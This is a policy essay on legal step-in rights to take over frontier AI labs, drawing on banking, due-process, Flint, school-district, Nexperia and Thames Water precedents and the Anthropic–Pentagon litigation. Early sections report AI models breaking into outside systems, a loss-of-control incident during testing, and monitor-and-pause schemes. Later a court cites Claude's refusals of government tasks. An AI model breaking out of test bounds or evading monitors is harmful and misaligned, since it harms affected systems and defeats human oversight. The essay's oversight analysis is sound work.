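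The result for a late report depends just as much on the starting date. If SB 53's 15-day limit had applied and had run from the late-May observation, OpenAI would have been late by about 10 June, a month before the break-in. If the limit had run from the 27 June alert, OpenAI would have been late on 12 July, while the break-in was under way. If it had run from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August, and it disclosed the incident well before then. Under current law, the trigger would not have been met.

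The remaining triggers would have been of little use. OpenAI had rated one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, below "critical", and its framework required most safeguards at that level only for release. An auditor could have argued that the security controls were inadequate, but the outside review came out on 26 August and did not cover that. No company reported stolen weights, and no government had ordered the tests to stop. Astra approached its top threshold without every safeguard in place, but OpenAI paused the affected work, so a clause that allowed time for repair would have left the managers in charge.

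Anthropic's cases would have triggered a loss-of-control clause on 24 July, about three months after the earliest of the first three incidents, and again in August for the January incident, which Anthropic had missed in its first search. In the British test, the AI Security Institute detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026). The lab did not know about the incident for those six days, so a clause should require testers to report to the holder of the step-in right as well as to the lab.

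A takeover probably would not have helped in any of these cases. By the time outsiders knew enough to step in, the companies had stopped the tests and were investigating. The most valuable intervention would have been to stop OpenAI's tests in late May or on 27 June, which would have required a much smaller power, exercised much faster.

Under a procedure OpenAI has adopted, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a monitor alerts staff when a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, and the procedure applies to the activity rather than the firm. However, OpenAI's own staff operate it, and they are expected rather than required to pause.

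### False alarms

A sensitive trigger catches more breaches but also accuses more labs that have done nothing wrong. Suppose an outside inspector checks a lab 20 times a year and a serious breach exists on 2% of those occasions. The inspector detects 80% of real breaches and wrongly reports one in 5% of the other checks. These figures are invented, but they are not unfriendly to the inspector. In an average year:

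- real breaches: 20 × 0.02 = 0.4
- true alarms: 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32
- false alarms: 19.6 × 0.05 = 0.98

The inspector raises about 1.3 alarms a year, of which 0.32, or about 25%, are real. The share is low because there are many more occasions for a false alarm than for a true one. If each alarm led to a takeover, about one takeover a year would be a mistake. No company would agree to that, and a legislature probably wouldn't impose it.

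Anthropic's search of its old records shows the same problem on a far larger scale. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for possible internet access. A second scan of the flagged transcripts, using Claude, found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. The first scan was crude by design, and it was useful because a flag led only to a closer look. False alarms matter more when they interrupt someone's work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

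A 25% chance of a serious breach could justify a takeover if the breach might be catastrophic, but a pause may be better. At these odds, a takeover is worthwhile if it would prevent about three times as much harm in a real case as it would cause in a mistaken one. A pause might prevent most of the same harm while causing only a small fraction as much, and it gives the inspector time to check again.

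A second check makes a confirmed alarm much more likely to be real. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, both checks will confirm 0.26 real breaches a year and only 0.05 false ones. About 84% of confirmed alarms are then real, and a mistaken takeover happens about once in 20 years. However, requiring both checks to agree means missing 36% of real breaches instead of 20%. The errors also might not be independent, since two evaluators who use similar tests could easily make the same mistake, so the second check should use different people and, as far as possible, different methods.

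This arithmetic supports using graduated steps like those for banks, but with much faster first steps. The models that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, so a first step that took a week would have come after the attack ended. One alarm could pause a training run or test within the hour. A confirmed alarm could stop all work on the model and set a deadline for repairs. Takeover would follow if the managers missed the deadline, defied the order or kept the inspector from checking. Labs would also have less reason to hide a first mistake, since admitting it would lead to a pause rather than a takeover.

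## How a takeover is contested

Some takeovers will be mistakes, even if a second inspector confirms every alarm, so a lab's managers need a way to contest them. The main choice is whether they can do so before or after control passes. A hearing beforehand can prevent a mistake, but it leaves the managers in charge while the danger continues and gives dishonest ones time to hide evidence. If the controller takes over first and a court reviews the decision later, the managers may win their case after they have already lost most of what they were trying to protect.

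### Hearing first or action first

The US government must give people due process, meaning fair procedures, when it takes away their liberty or property. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits on the strength of written medical reports, without first holding a hearing. The Court allowed this, and told judges to weigh three things:

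1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would reduce that risk
3. what the extra safeguard would cost the government and the public

Eldridge lost because the medical reports were fairly reliable and he could still get a full hearing later, with back payments if he won.

In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld a federal regulator's seizure of a savings association without a prior hearing. The regulator had put a conservator in charge of the association, in Long Beach, California, in 1946, alleging unlawful and unsafe management. The Court called the procedure "drastic" but reasoned that savings associations depend on their customers' confidence. Few customers would leave their money in one during a public investigation, so holding a hearing first could destroy the association. The Court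 also noted that governments had long supervised banks closely, and that the association had accepted a federal charter, so it couldn't keep the benefits of the law that granted the charter while attacking one of that law's main conditions.

In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the FDIC had suspended James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, without a hearing after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to the agency. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within another 60, and the Supreme Court unanimously found this soon enough. It reasoned that the public had an important interest in prompt action, and that the indictment gave some assurance that the suspension was not baseless, because the grand jury, an independent panel of citizens, had already found enough evidence to prosecute.

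These reasons apply only partly to AI labs. News of a hearing would not start a run on a lab, but it might prompt someone to copy the weights or delete the logs. That risk would justify acting before a hearing after a suspected theft or a loss of control, but not over a late report, where a week's delay usually does little harm. *Mallen* also supports the second check described earlier, since a separate inspector who confirms an alarm does roughly what the grand jury did. Under the *Mathews* test, a confirmed alarm would justify acting first far more easily than an unconfirmed one.

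Due process binds governments, so a private company that holds a contractual step-in right does not have to satisfy *Mathews*. The parties can set their own procedure in the contract. In *D.H. Overmyer Co. v. Frick Co.* (1972), the Supreme Court enforced a clause waiving a company's right to notice and a hearing before judgment on a debt. The company had lawyers, understood the clause and got something in return. A frontier lab would have difficulty arguing that it was less sophisticated than that company.

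### Thirty days to sue

The 30-day limit on challenging a takeover applies to national banks and applied to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In a suit against the FHFA, the judge can only dismiss the suit or order the agency to remove itself.

Apart from that challenge, courts cannot "restrain or affect" what the FDIC or the FHFA does as conservator or receiver. This bar protects people who deal with the controller. For example, a bank that buys a failed competitor needs to know that a judge won't cancel the sale a few days later. Courts can still act if a controller goes beyond its legal powers, and people with claims against the failed firm can still seek money.

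The bar came up in a case about federal agencies' use of Anthropic's models. The FHFA was among the agencies that stopped using the models on President Trump's orders in February 2026. When a judge later ruled against those agencies, she excluded the FHFA's actions as conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from her ruling. The government had cited the bar and Anthropic had not responded to that point, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

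Thirty days is a reasonable limit for an AI lab too, but a controller with all the directors' powers also controls the company's lawyers and bank accounts, and is unlikely to use them to contest its own takeover. A step-in clause should therefore let the old board keep the right to bring the challenge, along with enough of the company's money to pay for it.

### Seizure without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to close the country's steel mills, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of them. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. Five years earlier, Congress had considered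 giving presidents the power of seizure in labour disputes and decided against it.

The Court was able to rule within 55 days of the seizure because it only had to decide whether anyone had given the president this power, not how much steel the army required. A president who seized an AI lab without clear authority from Congress would face the same objection, and probably a quick ruling.

*Youngstown* is much less help to a company that loses customers but keeps control of its business. Anthropic relied on the case in 2026 to challenge Trump's order that every federal agency stop using its technology. The California judge ruled for Anthropic on most of its other claims, but she ruled for the government on this one because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority to give such an order.

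### Who pays

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, even if it later gives the property back. In 1943 the government took over coal mines to prevent a strike and left the owners' managers to run them. The Supreme Court decided in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) that this was a taking and that the government had to cover the operating losses its control had caused, which came to about $2,200 for one small company.

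Bank owners have had less success contesting takeovers. In *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), a federal appeals court held that regulators had not taken a bank's property by closing it, because owners in such a closely regulated business cannot expect to keep regulators out. AI companies have no comparable history of supervision, so their owners would have a stronger claim than bank owners. That claim would be weaker if they had signed a takeover clause or held a licence that included one.

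Shareholders in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have spent more than a decade testing these limits. In August 2012, the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the fixed dividend on the Treasury's senior shares with nearly all of the companies' net worth above a small reserve, which left nothing for other shareholders. Those shareholders argued that a conservator is supposed to preserve a company's assets. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the bar on courts restraining the FHFA blocked this claim, because the law lets the FHFA as conservator act in the public's interest even when that isn't best for the companies.

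The shareholders won a different point in *Collins*. Congress had allowed the president to dismiss the FHFA's director only for cause, and the Court found this unconstitutional because a single director held the agency's executive power. But the Court didn't undo the payments, and lower courts later found that the restriction had not harmed the shareholders. They had more success under contract law in 2023, when a jury in Washington awarded them $612 million after finding that the 2012 change had broken an implied promise of good faith in the terms of their shares.

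Both the lab and the public would want the head of an AI takeover agency to be independent of the White House, but under *Collins*, the legal protection that would secure this independence may be unconstitutional.

Shareholders in the British bank Northern Rock also lost in court. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008, after a run by depositors had forced the bank to rely on public loans and guarantees. The law required the independent valuer to assume that the state had withdrawn this support and that the bank had gone into administration. On those assumptions the shares were worth nothing, so the shareholders received no compensation. The English courts upheld the scheme, and in *Grainger v United Kingdom* (2012) the European Court of Human Rights rejected the shareholders' complaint as manifestly ill-founded. Both accepted that owners should not profit from support that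 taxpayers had provided.

A valuer could not plausibly assume that a thriving AI lab was insolvent, so a government that took one over on safety grounds might have to pay something close to its market price, or at least a fair price for the months the government controlled it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Nobody has yet taken over a frontier lab, so no court has reviewed such a decision. The closest case is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The government distanced itself from the company rather than running it, but judges had to decide how far to trust officials who said that an AI developer was a danger to national security.

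In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to drop those too. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

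Hegseth didn't carry out the second threat, so no court has decided whether the Act would have allowed it. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who has worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, doubts that the Act clearly lets the government compel a company to make a new product, even one as simple as a mask. jhallard adds that a retrained model is even harder to order because officials can't say precisely what they want.

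On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He formalized the designation on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The notice arrived on 4 March, but Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March.

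Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it due process. The government's whole case rested on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, the undersecretary negotiating the contract, wrote on the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael's main fear was that Anthropic could switch Claude off or change it during a military operation. But Anthropic has no access to the models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and government lawyers later stopped relying on the point.

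That mistake is good evidence for holding a hearing first, because Anthropic could have corrected it in one meeting. The government also had trouble explaining why it could not wait. The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), where two of three judges upheld the second designation on 25 September. They found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concerns. Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users, and the two sides had recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an ongoing military operation. The statute lets an agency act first and give notice later if national security is urgently at stake, and the majority thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance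 to respond.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can pose a supply-chain risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Notice after the event** | Unlawful, as the government had not shown urgency | Lawful |
| **Reason for the designation** | Anthropic's criticism of the government | Its refusal of a contract term |
| **Result** | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

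The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference. The majority decided that its statute did not require bad motives and, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), considered what Anthropic does rather than why. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, prefers the dissent of Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who thought Congress was targeting deceptive acts of subversion. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied too much on a dictionary and too little on what Congress had said about the threat. Thayer (2026), by contrast, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

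Drafters of a step-in clause face the same choice. A trigger that ignores motives is quicker to apply, which is a good reason to use one for cases where a model breaks into someone's systems. But the majority's reading shows that such a trigger can also apply to a company because it openly insists on its contract terms. Drafters can avoid this by naming the events that count instead of using a broad word like "risk".

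On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the petition's claim that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote that it would probably agree to a rehearing, having reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling too (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

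### What a judge can decide quickly

Neither court had to decide whether Claude was dangerous. Lin found that Pentagon rules assigned the risk assessment to a different undersecretary from the one who wrote it. The statute also required a discussion of milder measures, but she found only a standard sentence saying that none was available. These questions concerned documents, and Parloff, who covered the July hearing for the legal site Lawfare, notes that both sides agreed Lin could decide the case on the written record, without a trial.

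A judge could handle similar questions about an AI takeover within days:

- Did the event named in the clause happen?
- Did the right person make the decision, and give reasons?
- Is there evidence for it from someone other than the party that wants control?
- Is the controller staying within the powers granted?

It is much harder to establish whether a model is dangerous. Even OpenAI, with its own staff and complete access, needed more than three weeks to confirm its rating of Astra. It is just as hard to tell whether a lab's safeguards are good enough, or whether its managers could fix the problem themselves. Judges who can't answer such questions tend to defer to whoever made the decision, as the D.C. Circuit did on national security. If a clause allows a takeover whenever a model is "dangerous", the holder's opinion may in practice be final.

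Technical experts can help fill this gap. US nuclear law allows licensing disputes to go to a board of three, with one member who knows how to run hearings and two who have technical training. The judge in the California prison case similarly relied on doctors. A similar panel for AI could examine a lab's test results and logs and report to the judge. Three outside investigators learned a good deal about OpenAI's models in six days, so a first opinion within two weeks seems possible if the panel already exists. Finding members would be harder, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the lab, its competitors or its critics. The two sides should therefore agree on a list of names before a dispute arises.

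### Secret evidence

The government may say that its evidence is too sensitive to share. The Cairo Review notes that when the government restricted access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, it gave no evidence or specifics to support its belief that someone had found a way round one model's safeguards. Secrecy can be justified in such a case because publishing the method would help people use it, but it also makes it hard for the company to answer the accusation.

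American courts give companies a limited right to see and answer the government's evidence in national security cases. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but not to see the classified evidence. Lin applied the same principle to Anthropic. This was easy to do because the government had filed its entire record in public and had no secrets to protect.

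In some British national security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the party it concerns. The advocate generally can't discuss the evidence with that party after seeing it. This is a serious handicap when the evidence is technical, because the party's engineers are best able to find any flaws in it. An AI lab could reduce the problem by having a few of its own lawyers and engineers cleared in advance. It would need to start early, as the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its top-secret clearance.

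### While the case is pending

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on 9 March. Lin issued a first order 17 days later, the D.C. Circuit refused a temporary block after 30 days, and the final rulings came in August and September. When it refused, the appeals court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The harm from a takeover would be less contained. Jhallard estimates that a model falls behind the frontier within about three months, so a lab that won its case after six months might get back a much weaker business.

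The first, temporary ruling would therefore matter more than the final one. Lawsuits can also limit the damage before any ruling. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that once Hegseth's order reached court, government lawyers said military contractors could still use Claude for other work, a far narrower ban than the one he had announced.

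A step-in clause could protect both sides during this period by initially limiting the controller to steps that can be reversed. The controller could pause a training run, lock down the weights and preserve the logs on the first day, since a court can reverse those steps. It would have to wait for a judge's first ruling before deleting a model, selling the company's assets or showing its research to anyone outside. If waiting would be dangerous, for example because a model was still spreading copies of itself, the controller could ask the judge for permission that day.

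## How takeovers fail

A takeover can fail even if it survives every court challenge. In Flint, Michigan, the controllers had the wrong goal. State officials who took over American school districts mostly ran them no better than the elected boards had. At the chipmaker Nexperia, a Dutch court suspended the chief executive, but the company's Chinese unit stopped taking orders from headquarters. At Thames Water, ministers thought their takeover power was too costly to use. Takeovers can also last for decades, as in *Plata* and at Fannie Mae, or be triggered too late, as at Silicon Valley Bank.

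### Flint and the wrong mandate

Michigan law allows the state to appoint an emergency manager for a city in financial trouble. The manager takes over the powers of the mayor and council. Four people held the post in Flint, a city of about 100,000, between December 2011 and April 2015.

Flint had bought treated water from Detroit for decades. In 2013 the city committed to a new regional pipeline that it expected to be cheaper, and on 25 April 2014 it switched to the Flint River, which it planned to use until the pipeline was ready. Governor Rick Snyder later appointed a task force to investigate. MIRS News Service's *Flint task force slams EM law, all levels of government* (2016) quotes the task force's finding that "emergency managers, not locally elected officials" decided to use the river.

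River water is more corrosive than Detroit's, and Flint did not add the chemicals that stop water from attacking pipes, so lead from old pipes got into the drinking water. Residents complained about the smell and colour almost at once, and in October 2014 General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it was corroding parts. Detroit offered to reconnect the city in January 2015, but the emergency manager declined. In March the council voted 7–1 to return to Detroit's water. Jerry Ambrose, the manager at the time, had the power to ignore the vote and called it "incomprehensible" because Detroit's water would cost more than $12 million a year.

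Ambrose left the next month, but the city still could not return to Detroit's water supply without the state's approval, a condition of a $7 million state loan it had accepted. That September a local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, showed that more children had high blood lead levels after the switch. The Michigan Civil Rights Commission's *Flint Water Crisis Report* records that the state health department confirmed her analysis on 1 October 2015, and that Flint returned to Detroit water on 16 October.

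The Flint Water Advisory Task Force mainly blamed the state for the city's water crisis. *Flint Water Advisory Task Force Issues Final Report on Flint Water Crisis* (Torrence, 2016) quotes its conclusion that state agencies' failures and the emergency managers' "misjudgments" caused the crisis. *Task force slams Flint crisis* (Egan and Dolan, 2016) reports a further finding that the emergency manager law had contributed by removing checks and balances.

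The law required managers to restore both a city's finances and its capacity to provide services essential to public health and safety. But a manager got the job because of a deficit and left when it was under control, so the financial duty took priority in practice. The closest AI equivalent would be a controller who takes charge of a lab to keep it solvent and might cut the safety team to save money.

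The best argument against blaming the takeover is that Michigan's environmental regulator made the worst mistake. Its staff told Flint that the city did not yet need to control corrosion. Michigan Public (2016) reports that task force co-chair Chris Kolb singled out the agency because it "never backed off" its decisions despite the warnings. An elected mayor who received the same advice might well have used the same water, and the city council had voted for the pipeline.

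That is a good defence of the original switch, but a weaker one of the year that followed. Bridge Michigan's *Flint report offers damning verdict* notes that successive managers kept the city on the river despite mounting complaints. If the council had still been in charge and had found the money, its vote could have ended the exposure almost seven months sooner. The councillors didn't know about the lead, but they were responding to people who disliked the water and could vote them out.

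### School districts and the lack of a better operator

Even a controller with the right goal has to be better at the job than the people it replaces. Since the late 1980s, American states have taken over school districts with very low test scores or serious financial trouble. In a takeover, the state assumes the powers of the district's elected board and often installs its own superintendent.

Schueler and Bleiberg (2022), in *Evaluating Education Governance*, tracked every state takeover of a school district up to 2016. They measured the effect on learning of the 35 that occurred between the school years 2010–11 and 2015–16. As Brookings' *Do state takeovers of school districts work* explains, states set different tests, so Schueler and Bleiberg used data that put maths and reading scores on a common national scale. They then compared the change in scores after a takeover with the change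 over the same years in districts that kept local control.

On average, state takeovers of struggling schools did not raise test scores. Chalkbeat's *Struggling schools don’t get a boost from state takeovers, study shows* reports that English scores generally dipped in the first few years and that this effect had disappeared by year four. Takeovers had no clear effect on maths scores at any point.

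This method assumes that the two groups of districts would otherwise have moved in parallel. The comparison could understate how useful takeovers are if states step in when a district is getting worse, and overstate it if they step in at a temporary low point. Results also varied a lot around the average. Schueler and Bleiberg found that takeovers were least effective in districts whose scores had been higher to begin with, perhaps because those districts had less to gain. Camden, New Jersey, was among the places that did better. Takeovers can work, but UVA School of Education and Human Development's *Q&A*, an article on Schueler's research, describes the successes as "outliers".

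Newer research has not changed this conclusion much. According to the Jacksonville Public Education Fund's *When State Control Steps In*, a 2024 study by Schueler followed takeovers from 2010 to 2018 and found that they rarely led to meaningful gains in scores, even nearly a decade later. *How State Takeovers of School Districts Affect Education Finance, 1990 to 2019* (Lyon, Bleiberg and Schueler, 2025) examines spending instead. Education Week's *State Takeovers of School Districts Still Happen. New Research Questions Their Value* (2024) reports, from an earlier version of that study, that spending rose after takeovers but hardly at all in majority-Black districts, which states target most often.

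Houston is the most important recent case, and its results look better. Texas took over the district, the state's largest, in June 2023. The trigger was close to automatic because a 2015 law requires the state to close a school or replace the district's board after the school fails five years in a row. The state's appointee, Mike Miles, lengthened school days, hired learning coaches and raised salaries. Dey and Reid (2026), in *Houston ISD’s state takeover playbook is costing a fortune*, describe a middle school that later earned its first A rating from the state.

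The improvement was expensive. The district spent about $2,200 more per student at half of its schools, according to Dey and Reid. It took nearly $450 million from its reserves in the first two years, laid off roughly 1,500 central-office staff and cut 85 bus routes. It has also lost 21,000 students since the takeover began, which means about $190 million less in state funding. Robinson reports in *State takeovers of struggling Texas school districts come at a high cost* that the number of uncertified teachers also rose. It is therefore hard to tell whether better management or more spending produced Houston's improvement. Test scores are also harder to compare, because the students who left may differ from those who stayed.

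It is also unclear when the state takeover of Houston's school district will end. *Houston ISD's state takeover timeline could face step back* (ABC13 Houston, 2026) reports that the state will not return control until no school has failed for several years running, and that four elementary schools got failing grades in August. The state's plans may change before then. *Managers in Texas takeover school districts brace for removal* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, is choosing a new education commissioner, who could replace any or all of the appointed managers. A controller at an AI lab who answered to an elected government could be removed just as suddenly, partway through fixing the lab's problems.

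A controller at an AI lab would have an easier task than one at a school district in one respect, because stopping a dangerous training run takes less skill than teaching a city's children to read, and nobody would judge the controller on the quality of the next model. But an emergency takeover might last only months, and the school districts did worst in the early years of their takeovers, while everyone was adjusting to the new management.

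### Nexperia and control on paper

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It is based in the Netherlands and has factories in Germany and Britain, but it belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods because he feared that Zhang was moving technology and production out of Europe. His order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, but not run the company. The takeover came in early October from the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes about how companies are run, at the request of Nexperia's European executives. The court suspended Zhang, appointed an independent director with a deciding vote and put all but one of the company's shares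 in the hands of a custodian.

That transfer of control was legally as complete as any in this field, but in practice it did not extend to Nexperia's operations in China. On 4 October China banned exports from those operations, including a plant in Dongguan that turns wafers made in Europe into finished chips. The head of the Chinese unit said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026) that about 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from Dongguan before the dispute. The Chinese unit told its staff that they could refuse instructions from the Netherlands. Headquarters stopped sending wafers to the unit, saying the unit had not paid for them. Headquarters then had too little capacity to package its wafers, and the Chinese unit had too few wafers to package. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and Honda had to stop work at a plant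 in Mexico.

China started allowing exports again in November, after trade talks with the United States, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November 2025. But the court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into how the company had been run. The two halves of Nexperia have since grown further apart:

- The Chinese unit began looking for other sources of wafers in late 2025, and by September 2026 it had resumed operations at Dongguan and largely rebuilt its supply chain, according to Yicai Global.
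- Wingtech sued in China. China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) puts the claim against Nexperia and others at 8 billion yuan.
- A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, as Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports from a Wingtech filing.
- Headquarters asked for its Chinese subsidiaries' financial data and got no substantive answer, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).
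- In November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber placed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with Nexperia and its managers (Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) covers the ruling).

The court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would like to buy a stake in Nexperia, possibly a majority one. The company is already largely divided. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech accuses the officials of having proposed to split off the Chinese operations, and that the officials deny planning to divide the company.

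Karremans used a law meant to keep essential goods available, but the immediate result was a shortage of chips. The takeover's defenders can still say that it achieved its main purpose, if that was to stop Zhang from emptying the European factories. Those factories are still there under independent management, and Nexperia says that the Chinese freeze doesn't affect its daily operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. No one can know what Zhang would have done without the takeover.

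Nexperia is also an extreme case, because a powerful government took the side of the disobedient unit. An American controller would not face that problem at a purely American AI lab. But to survive without headquarters, the Chinese unit relied not only on Beijing's protection but also on its own premises, staff and customers, and after some months its own suppliers. An AI lab's overseas office might need even less if it had a copy of the weights and a cooperative data centre operator.

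### Thames Water and the power too costly to use

Thames Water, which serves about 16 million people in and around London, has been close to collapse since its shareholders cancelled planned investment in 2024. The Water Industry Act 1991 lets ministers ask the High Court to put a water company into special administration. The two main grounds are that the company cannot pay its debts or that it has seriously breached its main duties. The second ground makes this one of the few takeover laws that can apply to a solvent company because it performs badly.

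Ministers have said for a year and a half that they might put Thames Water into special administration. When the investment firm KKR abandoned a planned rescue in June 2025, the government told MPs that it was "ready to intervene" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That summer it hired advisers to plan for special administration. In January 2026 a minister promised not to hesitate if Thames became insolvent, but added that the government supported a "market-led solution" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

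In March, London & Valley Water, a consortium of Thames Water's senior lenders, proposed a market solution. The environment secretary, Emma Reynolds, objected in June, telling the Commons that customers would bear an unfair cost and important investment would come late, but she left the decision to Ofwat, the water regulator (*2026 Statement on Thames Water*). In July, Thames Water's chief executive said its cash would last only until October, according to Morning Star's *Burnham urged to clarify nationalisation plan as Thames Water ‘months from bankruptcy’* (2026). Armstrong (2026) reported in *Burnham risks £2bn bill in Thames Water special administration* that Andy Burnham, who was about to become prime minister, was set to go ahead with special administration.

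By late August, Burnham was considering a change in insolvency law instead of special administration (Mahmood (2026), *Andy Burnham looks at changing insolvency laws*). By mid-November, *Zack Polanski Attacks Labour's Water Industry Links* (Mortimer (2026)) referred to a decision to shelve special administration. Polanski, the Green leader, suggested that Labour's ties to the water industry explained the decision. Labour MPs denied this.

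Ministers and officials gave their own reasons. The environment secretary, now Angela Eagle, said in September that Thames was not "technically insolvent". Officials warned that the government would have to pay a "significant price" because administrators must try to get creditors a good return. We Own It's *Our response to Defra's letter* quotes a letter of 4 November in which the environment department described the company as "stable" and said there was a "high bar" for special administration.

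Two campaign groups dispute nearly all of this. We Own It, which wants public ownership, argues that a company whose shareholders have walked away cannot be stable. Good Law Project's *Thames Water* (2026) argues that an administrator's overriding duty is to deliver water and sewage services, not to repay lenders. It adds that Thames has been breaching its licence for more than two years and keeps going only because Ofwat accepted its recovery plan. Ofwat could therefore, it argues, make Thames insolvent by rejecting the plan.

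MPs on the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee wanted special administration too, but partly agreed with ministers about the law. *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation* (2026) says that the rules are so vague that an application based on performance alone "risks a legal battle", and that insolvency appears to be the only credible route. No court has settled whether poor performance alone is enough, because no government has ever put a water company into special administration.

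The remaining trigger is insolvency, which Thames's lenders, who have the most to lose from a takeover, can prevent by lending more. The company was due to run out of cash in October but did not, because creditors provided more. *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors* (Wraight, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the company agreed with senior creditors to postpone its 2027 debt repayments to March 2028. A court will consider the agreement on 13 January. A lab's investors or cloud providers could keep it from reaching a financial trigger in the same way.

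Perhaps the threat worked without being carried out. The consortium said in July that it was improving its offer to keep Thames out of public ownership. Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026) gives the latest terms: £3.5 billion of equity, a write-off of £6.4 billion of debt, and a "golden share" that would let the government enforce the new owners' promises. The equity is only slightly higher than the £3.35 billion offered in March, but the golden share is a real concession. The board has recommended the deal to Ofwat, but according to Wraight's *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* (2026), it is not binding, and Ofwat had not decided by 2 December.

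If the deal goes through and the service improves, ministers will have avoided a large bill by waiting. But the threat of special administration did little for customers before Thames Water ran short of money. Reynolds told MPs that the company had underperformed for 15 years.

### What better design could prevent

Vague triggers are the easiest of these faults to fix. The committee recommends clearer thresholds for poor performance and wants ministers to be able to act when a company ignores an order, such as one to raise new equity. In its later report, *Reforming the water sector* (2026), the committee asks for earlier turnaround measures, backed by the "real threat" of special administration. Clearer thresholds would also help a step-in clause for an AI lab, but someone would still have to pay to run the lab. Drafters can decide in advance who pays, or build up a fund as American banks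 do, but taking over a very large company would still be expensive.

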